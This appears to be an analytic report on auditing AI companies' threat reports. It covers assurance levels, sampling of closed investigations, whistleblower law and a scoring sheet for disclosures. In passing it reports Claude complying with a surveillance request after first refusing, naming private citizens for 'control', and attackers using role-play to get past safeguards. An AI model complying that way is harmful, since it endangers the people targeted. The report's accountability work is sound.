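METR's investigators and California's lawyers both got involved after something had gone wrong. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, would have outsiders check AI companies routinely. Auditors would use confidential information to test companies' claims about safety and security and to compare their practices with relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more cannot replace audits, because many of the details are secret for good reasons and take expertise to interpret.

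The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

- **AAL-1** is roughly the best of current practice. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access to non-public information, and rely heavily on what the company tells them.
- **AAL-2** requires deeper access, so that auditors can check more of the company's statements for themselves and look at how the organisation works as well as at its models.
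- **AAL-3** and **AAL-4** move towards continuous checking that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The highest level is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. METR's work at OpenAI was closer to AAL-1. The transcripts were unusually detailed, but the investigators had six days, an agreed list of questions and no direct access to the systems that held the data.

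An outside assessment is also hard to judge unless its report states the terms on which the assessors worked. If a company says only that "external experts reviewed our findings", readers can't tell whether they spent an hour watching a slide presentation or a month examining the logs. METR's report is a good model because it gives the dates, the data, the financial terms, the redaction rights and the questions METR could not ask.

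### Auditing closed investigations

The same approach would work for threat reports, and much of it is ordinary accounting. A company would first publish its rules for inclusion. A hypothetical rule would be to publish every confirmed operation that the company attributes to a government or that harmed an identifiable victim, unless publication would endanger someone or spoil a police investigation. Anthropic's explanation that it picked the most notable and novel cases is honest but too vague for an auditor to test.

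The auditor would then read the files for a random sample of the investigations that the company had closed without publishing, and decide whether each one met the rules for publication. Suppose a company closed 400 investigations in a year and published 20, and the auditor reads 60 of the other 380. If 3 of the 60 should have been published, the best estimate for all 380 is 5%, or 19 cases. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 5 to 50. Even 5 would mean that the company had broken its own rules several times.

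If the auditor found no such cases among the 60, the rest could still include as many as 17, at 95% confidence. With a sample of this size, the auditor can therefore catch a company that routinely hides cases, but could easily miss a single embarrassing one. For rare and serious types, such as biological misuse, the auditor should read every file.

The auditor must choose which files to sample, because a company that chooses them can leave out the embarrassing ones without altering any. The auditor must also check that the list of investigations is complete, which METR did by starting from the messages and working back to the transcripts. For threat reports, an auditor could randomly select 100 accounts the company banned for hacking and look for the investigation behind each ban. If 30 had none, the list of closed investigations would not reliably show what the company knew.

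A company might also avoid the audit by never closing a difficult case. The simplest remedy is to include in the audit any investigation open for more than, say, six months, and have the auditor check whether there is a real reason for the delay.

### Objections to audits

Privacy is the most serious objection. An investigation file may contain a user's private conversations, and some of the users will turn out to be innocent. METR's work is little help because its transcripts recorded the company's own agents rather than customers. An auditor could reduce the intrusion by working on the company's premises, taking no copies and reading the investigators' summary first, with names removed. But summaries can be wrong or slanted, so the auditor would sometimes still have to read the original conversations. Showing them to a few more strangers seems acceptable for a few dozen files a year, but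 not for a permanent search through everyone's chats.

An audit could cost less than METR's analysis, which used about $400,000 in computing because it covered more than a thousand very long transcripts. Reading 60 investigation files at a day each would take one person about three months. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford this, but a small developer might need a smaller sample or an audit every few years.

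Keeping the auditor independent is harder. An auditor that the company hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient, and METR's experience shows that unpaid investigators feel some of the same pressure. A regulator could choose the auditor and charge the company, much as New York's new office will charge large developers for its running costs. The company then could not punish a critical auditor by hiring someone else. The regulator might have its own reasons to be lenient with a large local employer, so the auditor's report should still be public.

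Companies also have secrets to protect, including how they detect threat actors and what the police have told them. Auditors can see these without publishing them. In most cases the public needs only the number of files the auditor read, the number that broke the rules, and the reasons. But a company could use secrecy as an excuse to remove an unwelcome conclusion. METR's redaction statement partly addresses this risk, and a stronger safeguard would let an independent third party settle disputes about what to remove. At a minimum, an auditor should always have the right to say that the company removed something important.

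### Whistleblowers and missing records

An audit cannot find what nobody wrote down, and there may be no file to sample if a manager tells an investigator not to open a case. At OpenAI, the team that saw the warning signs in May knew something that the leaders responsible for the July response did not. An auditor who read only the July incident file could have missed it too.

Employees can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's ban of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, became public because someone told a newspaper. An employee can also say that a file is misleading, or that the company changed a conclusion after its lawyers saw it.

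California's SB 53 protects only a few of these people. Its main protections cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such concerns. The law might therefore protect an employee who disclosed that a threat report made false claims about a biological weapons case, but probably not one who disclosed that the company had suppressed a report on a propaganda campaign. It does not protect disclosures to journalists.

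A whistleblower's account also needs checking. Employees may see only part of a case, misunderstand a reasonable decision or have a grievance against their manager. One person's account can't show how often something happens. Such an account is most useful when it helps an auditor decide where to look. For example, if an employee reports that the company drops cases involving large customers, the auditor can read every closed investigation of a large customer instead of relying on a random sample.

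## Which disclosure practices are the best signs of quality

Most readers will never see a company's files or hear from a whistleblower, so they have to judge the company by what it does in public. For each practice, they can ask how easily a company that only wanted to look open could fake it without being caught. Any company can write a long report, but few would publish an invented list of attackers' internet addresses, because other firms would search for those addresses and find nothing.

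### Practices that cost little

The length of a company's AI disclosure is a weak sign of its quality. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings by American public companies to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The share of companies that listed AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Among filings that mentioned AI, the average number of sentences about it rose from about five to about nine. Yet many of the risk passages remained generic or left out what the company was doing about the risk. Companies had earlier written more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, and researchers still disagree about whether the quality of those disclosures improved.

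Companies can face lawsuits and penalties for false statements in those filings. Voluntary threat reports carry less legal risk, so their length is probably an even weaker sign of quality. Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002 was 13 pages long and contained no indicators of compromise.

A striking case is just as easy to produce, because a company that stops hundreds of operations will always have a few good stories. These stories can also advertise the product. At the end of the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse, and answered that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". That may well be right, but a company that only wanted publicity would have given the same answer.

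General commitments are easy to make, so they are weak signs of quality unless they include a date. In the same report, Anthropic said it planned to release reports like that one "regularly". Its next collection of cases appeared ten months later, with a post on distillation in between. "Regularly" is too vague for readers to judge whether Anthropic kept to its plan.

### Ten practices ranked by the cost of faking them

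The table starts with the practice that would be hardest to fake. The order is a judgement, and the middle rows could easily be swapped.

| Practice | Why it is expensive | The cheap imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Strangers see the records and may reach an unwelcome conclusion | Thanks to unnamed "external experts" |
| Admitted failures of safeguards | Critics, regulators and lawyers can use them | "No safeguard is perfect" |
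| Checkable evidence | Other people can find the mistakes | A list of addresses that attackers abandoned long ago |
| Totals to compare cases with | The company has to explain next year's change | One huge total for everything from spam to spying |
| Follow-up on earlier cases | The company may have to report that its ban failed | A link to the old report |
| A published referral rule | Anyone can compare it with what the company did | "We share information where appropriate" |
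| Corrections | The company draws attention to its own error | A silent edit |
| Rules for inclusion | The company must publish dull or embarrassing cases that qualify | A rule too vague to require anything |
| A steady schedule | Investigators must write even when they are busy | Thin reports that fill the calendar |
| Confidence levels | Nothing, until someone compares them with later events | "High confidence" every time |

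A company gains much less from admitting that its safeguards failed than from admitting that criminals did something impressive with its model, because the second admission also shows customers that the model is powerful. In September 2026, Anthropic described how Claude refused to write a weekly "stability maintenance" report for a user linked to Chinese security services, then complied when the user asked again. Claude's answer named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In another case, a consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account but acknowledged that the ban did not affect the system, which runs on local models.

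Admissions like these can end up in court, as OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents did in California's complaint.

Follow-up can also be embarrassing, because it can show that exposing an operation did not end it. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian influence operation that the company had written about roughly a year earlier. The people behind it were trying to use OpenAI's models again, this time for content aimed at Africa and the UK, and were making videos with other companies' AI tools.

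A company can also act against its own interest by giving a low impact rating to a finding that suits it. OpenAI, which CyberScoop called "not a neutral party" on data centres, did this in June with the Chinese campaigns it had found. A low rating is better evidence of good faith in such a case than when the company has nothing to gain from a high one.

### How STREAM made advice checkable

Nobody can fairly score a company on advice such as "describe your evidence clearly", because readers will disagree about what is clear. STREAM, a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, addresses this problem for system cards, a related type of document that it calls model reports. It covers the parts that describe benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology.

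The standard has 28 items in six groups. The items cover details such as whether the report states the number of questions in the test, includes an example question and answer, and describes what result would prove its conclusion wrong. Each item has a list of minimum details and a longer list for full credit. A report partly satisfies an item if it includes all the minimum details, and fully satisfies it if it also includes all or most of the others. Scorers therefore look for particular details instead of arguing about clarity.

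*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three researchers scored every item separately and recorded their reasons. All three researchers then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies for objections before finalising them.

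Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, fully describing how the testers drew out the model's best performance, and naming a result that would disprove the conclusion. Individual tests did much worse than the reports combined. One o3 test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, and another met 8 of 22. The best result was 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini.

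A missing detail can mislead readers even when every number is correct. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Readers of OpenAI's report alone could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, when the easier version had probably hidden the improvement.

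McCaslin also led the work on STREAM, so the comparison is partly a demonstration by one of the standard's creators. But the companies published all three reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have written them to fit it, an advantage that later comparisons will lack.

STREAM's scorers also give a company credit for a dangerous detail it leaves out if an outside party confirms that the detail exists. This rule would suit threat reports well.

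### An illustrative scoring sheet

The scoring sheet below applies the same approach to threat reports. It is an untested illustration. Scorers give each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and give 0 if they cannot cite a passage or public record. A single report cannot show whether anyone holds a company accountable, so the accountability items apply to the company as a whole at the time of the report.

| Group | Item | 1 point | 2 points |
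|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Rule for inclusion | The company explains how it chose its cases | An outsider could use the rule to tell which cases qualify |
| Transparency | Totals | A wider total for at least one type of misuse | The number of confirmed operations for every type covered |
| Transparency | Safeguard failures | The company reports that someone got past a safeguard | It explains which safeguard failed and how |
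| Transparency | Impact | The harm or reach of the main cases | A rating or count for every case, with any doubts about it |
| Accountability | Referral rule | A public threshold for referrals | The threshold and how often the company used it |
| Accountability | Outside review | Outsiders read a case before publication | Outsiders examined the records of a case and published their terms |
| Accountability | Answers to outsiders | Staff discussed the findings with reporters or researchers | The company published its answers for everyone |
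| Accountability | Binding promise | A promise to publish, with a date or trigger | A promise that a regulator or court can enforce |
| Robustness | Checkable evidence | Technical traces or public sources for some cases | The same for every case, or a reason for leaving them out |
| Robustness | Confidence | Wording that shows doubt about who was responsible | A level of confidence, with grounds, for every attribution |
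| Robustness | Follow-up and corrections | A link to an earlier case | News of what happened next, or an open correction |
| Robustness | Schedule | Two other reports in the past 12 months | No gap of more than six months in the past two years |

The next table scores Anthropic's reports from November 2025 and September 2026, and OpenAI's October 2026 report on the Russian and Iranian "false front" operations. The scores for the OpenAI report are based on its headings and the passages news outlets quoted, so a 0 for it is weaker evidence than a 0 for either Anthropic report.

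| Item | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for inclusion | 0: reasons for publishing, but no rule | 1: the "most notable and novel" activity | 0: two cases with a common theme, but no rule |
| Totals | 0: only the 30 or so targets of one operation | 1: about 35 research efforts in the biology review | 0: only operations it had already exposed |
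| Safeguard failures | 2: role-play let the attackers "fly under the radar" | 2: Claude "was overcome on further prompting" | 1: operators used VPNs to avoid the ban on Russian users |
| Impact | 1: "a handful of successful intrusions" | 1: ratings for eight of nine influence operations | 2: ratings for both operations, and doubts about the operators' claims |
| Referral rule | 0: "as appropriate" | 0: "where appropriate" | 1: the new threshold after Tumbler Ridge |
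| Outside review | 0: none mentioned | 1: two experts read the biology chapter | 2: METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack |
| Answers to outsiders | 1: Klein's interview with CyberScoop | 1: Klein's comments to Volz | 1: Nimmo's comments on the June campaigns |
| Binding promise | 0: a "plan" to publish "regularly" | 0: no date or trigger | 0: no written duty to notify anyone, by its own account |
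| Checkable evidence | 0: no indicators | 1: indicators for most hacking cases, but none for GTG-10007 | 1: public fact-checks, but no names for the Iranian outlets |
| Confidence | 0: Chinese state sponsorship stated as fact | 1: levels for some attributions | 1: "appeared consistent with a commercial actor" |
| Follow-up and corrections | 2: an open correction within a day | 1: GTG-10002, "as previously reported" | 1: a comparison with the think tank in its August report |
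| Schedule | 1: reports in March and August | 1: reports in November and February | 2: no long gap since October 2024 |
| **Transparency** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **3 of 8** |
| **Accountability** | **1 of 8** | **2 of 8** | **4 of 8** |
| **Robustness** | **3 of 8** | **4 of 8** | **5 of 8** |

OpenAI scores zero for totals, even though Bot Mutiny notes that the company said it had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. A year earlier, OpenAI (2025) had counted more than 40 networks of all kinds. Both figures cover only cases the company had already made public, so readers learn nothing from them about the cases it did not disclose.

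OpenAI's evidence gets 1 point because outsiders can look up part of it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, describes a fact-check of a TikTok video that falsely claimed Ecuador was recruiting its citizens to fight for Ukraine. The Bolivian government also denied a fake audio clip's claim that it was about to cut off water to La Paz. The fact-check and the denial confirm that the fakes reached the public, but not who made them. On the Iranian side, Antoniuk reports that one outlet that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but OpenAI did not name it, so readers can't look it up.

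Anthropic loses a point on impact because of one case. It rated eight of its nine influence operations on the Breakout Scale, but gave no category to the one in which staff and contractors for Russian state media used Claude to write news. It explained that it could not tell what share of those outlets' work involved Claude. The rule is harsh on long reports, because a report loses the same point for one gap among nine cases as for one among two. It would be better to score a random sample of the same number of cases from each report.

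Anthropic gets close to full marks for stating how confident it is. It was highly confident that UAE officials were behind a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and cited a planning file that named senior officials as the intended readers. It had only low confidence that the person trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than part of it. A company that wanted headlines would probably have left that out. But in several hacking cases, Anthropic wrote only "likely" or "consistent with".

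The November 2025 report scores higher than the other two on follow-up and corrections because it contained an error, which Anthropic then fixed. This is a flaw in the scoring sheet, since a report should not score lower for having no errors. STREAM's scorers avoid this problem by marking some items "not applicable" and leaving them out of the count.

### What happens when the weights change

The three subscores should stay separate, because adding them up hides a choice about how much each one matters. With equal weights, OpenAI's report comes first by one point. If transparency counts double, or accountability is left out, Anthropic's September report comes first.

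| Weighting | Anthropic, November 2025 | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 7 | 11 | **12** |
| Transparency counts double | 10 | **16** | 15 |
| Accountability counts double | 8 | 13 | **16** |
| Robustness counts double | 10 | 15 | **17** |
| Accountability left out | 6 | **9** | 8 |

If the weights for transparency, accountability and robustness are *t*, *a* and *r*, Anthropic's September report scores 5*t* + 2*a* + 4*r* and OpenAI's scores 3*t* + 4*a* + 5*r*. Anthropic's ranks higher when 2*t* is greater than 2*a* + *r*. If accountability and robustness have equal weight, transparency must have more than 1.5 times that weight for Anthropic's report to rank higher.

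One disputed score can have the same effect. OpenAI gets 2 points for outside review because of METR's investigation, which did not concern misuse by a customer. A scorer who counted only reviews of threat reports would give it 0, and OpenAI's total would fall to 10, one point behind Anthropic's September report. The sheet can't be used to determine which company reports better.

Anthropic's September report beats its November report on all three subscores, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. The sheet is more useful for comparing a company's reports over time than for ranking companies.

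### Writing to the checklist

Once a company knows the scoring sheet, it can write its reports to get a high score. Often this does no harm. If a company publishes attackers' internet addresses only to gain a point, defenders still get them. STREAM is meant to work this way, since companies can use it as a checklist while writing.

Disclosure practices are less reliable signs of quality when a company can satisfy them with words alone. A company could add "we assess with medium confidence" to every attribution without changing how it reaches them, or admit one old, well-known safeguard failure. It could also split one investigation into three short reports to keep up its publication schedule.

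Changing some of the items would make this harder. Scorers could keep eight of the twelve fixed, to keep scores comparable over time, and draw the other four from a public pool of 20 after the reports come out. A company that had prepared for only five of the 20 would satisfy one of the four on average. It would have to improve across the whole pool to be sure of a high score, which is roughly what the scorers want. One item in the pool could be whether the report explains how the company discovered each case. Anthropic already explains this for the influence operations it reports. It found the one in the Central African Republic through a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, and the one in Kenya through a tip from OpenAI.

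A scorer could catch false or careless claims by picking ten factual claims at random from a report and asking the company to support each one, in confidence if necessary. Ten checks would find at least one failure 89% of the time if 20% of the report's claims would fail, but only 40% of the time if 5% would. This takes much less work than a full audit, but it only tests what the company chose to publish.

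Readers can use later events to test claims that nobody could check at the time. If a company called 20 attributions "likely" in the sense of ICD 203 (55 to 80%), and court cases or leaks later settled all of them, about 11 to 16 should turn out to be right. The company was probably too cautious if all 20 were right, and far too confident if only six were. In practice, later evidence will settle only a few attributions, and some of that evidence will come from governments that relied on the company's own report.

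Scorers could also test whether a company fixed what it claimed to have fixed. Companies often end their account of a case by saying they have strengthened their safeguards. Six months later, a tester could try the same trick with a harmless stand-in for the original request. In the Chinese surveillance case, the tester would ask Claude for a report on invented citizens, and ask again after it refused. If the trick still worked, the company would lose its points for that case. Companies would need to agree to these tests, or they might ban the tester.

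### Testing the sheet itself

A high score is useful only if it predicts something the scoresheet doesn't measure. For example, companies with high scores might have fewer cases that outsiders reveal before the companies do.

In two cases, the public seems to have first heard about AI misuse from outsiders rather than from the AI companies. Fortune (2026), citing Reuters and the security firm Gambit Security, reports that Russian-speaking criminals used the AI coding assistant Cursor to hack a Belgian chemical company and six other companies this year. Bot Mutiny summarises a BleepingComputer story about an attacker who used Claude agents against South Korean banks. Researchers found records of the attacker's Claude sessions in folders left open on the internet. The AI companies may have already banned the accounts without telling anyone, so they did not necessarily miss these cases.

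The share of all known cases that outsiders revealed first is a seriously flawed measure, because it falls when a company publishes more cases of its own. Suppose outsiders reveal five cases at each of two companies. The first company has also published 45 cases of its own, and the second has published five. Outsiders then revealed 10% of the first company's known cases and 50% of the second's, even though both may have missed the same number. The sheet already favours companies that publish often, so companies with high scores would almost automatically have a low share.

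A better measure is the share of cases found by outsiders that the company had already caught. Outsiders would need to see dated records of the bans to check this figure, because a company could otherwise claim to have known about every case.

Attention from outsiders can also distort the results. Researchers look harder at popular models, and a company that publishes a lot of technical detail makes related cases easier to find, so a good report could lead to more discoveries by outsiders. Validators should therefore record how outsiders found each case, and separately count the discoveries that began with the company's own report.

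The biggest problem is the small number of companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports regularly, and three companies can be ranked in only six orders, so scores that had nothing to do with detection would still rank them correctly one time in six. Companies that publish nothing would add little, because they would all be at the bottom. Scoring each company every six months for three years would give 18 results, but they would not be independent, since a company's reports are usually much like its previous ones.

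A test of usefulness could produce results sooner. Researchers could give groups of network defenders different reports and the same set of records, planted with traces of the attacks the reports describe, and count how many attacks each group found in a day. They could also track how often other companies credit a report with helping their own investigations, as OpenAI did in the "A2Z" case. These tests would mainly cover the robustness items, so good results would not show that the accountability items measure anything.

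Whichever test they choose, scorers should publish the scores and the prediction before the results are known. Otherwise they could adjust the items until the companies they already trusted scored highest. If an item predicts nothing after several years, they should drop it, unless the public has another reason to want the information.
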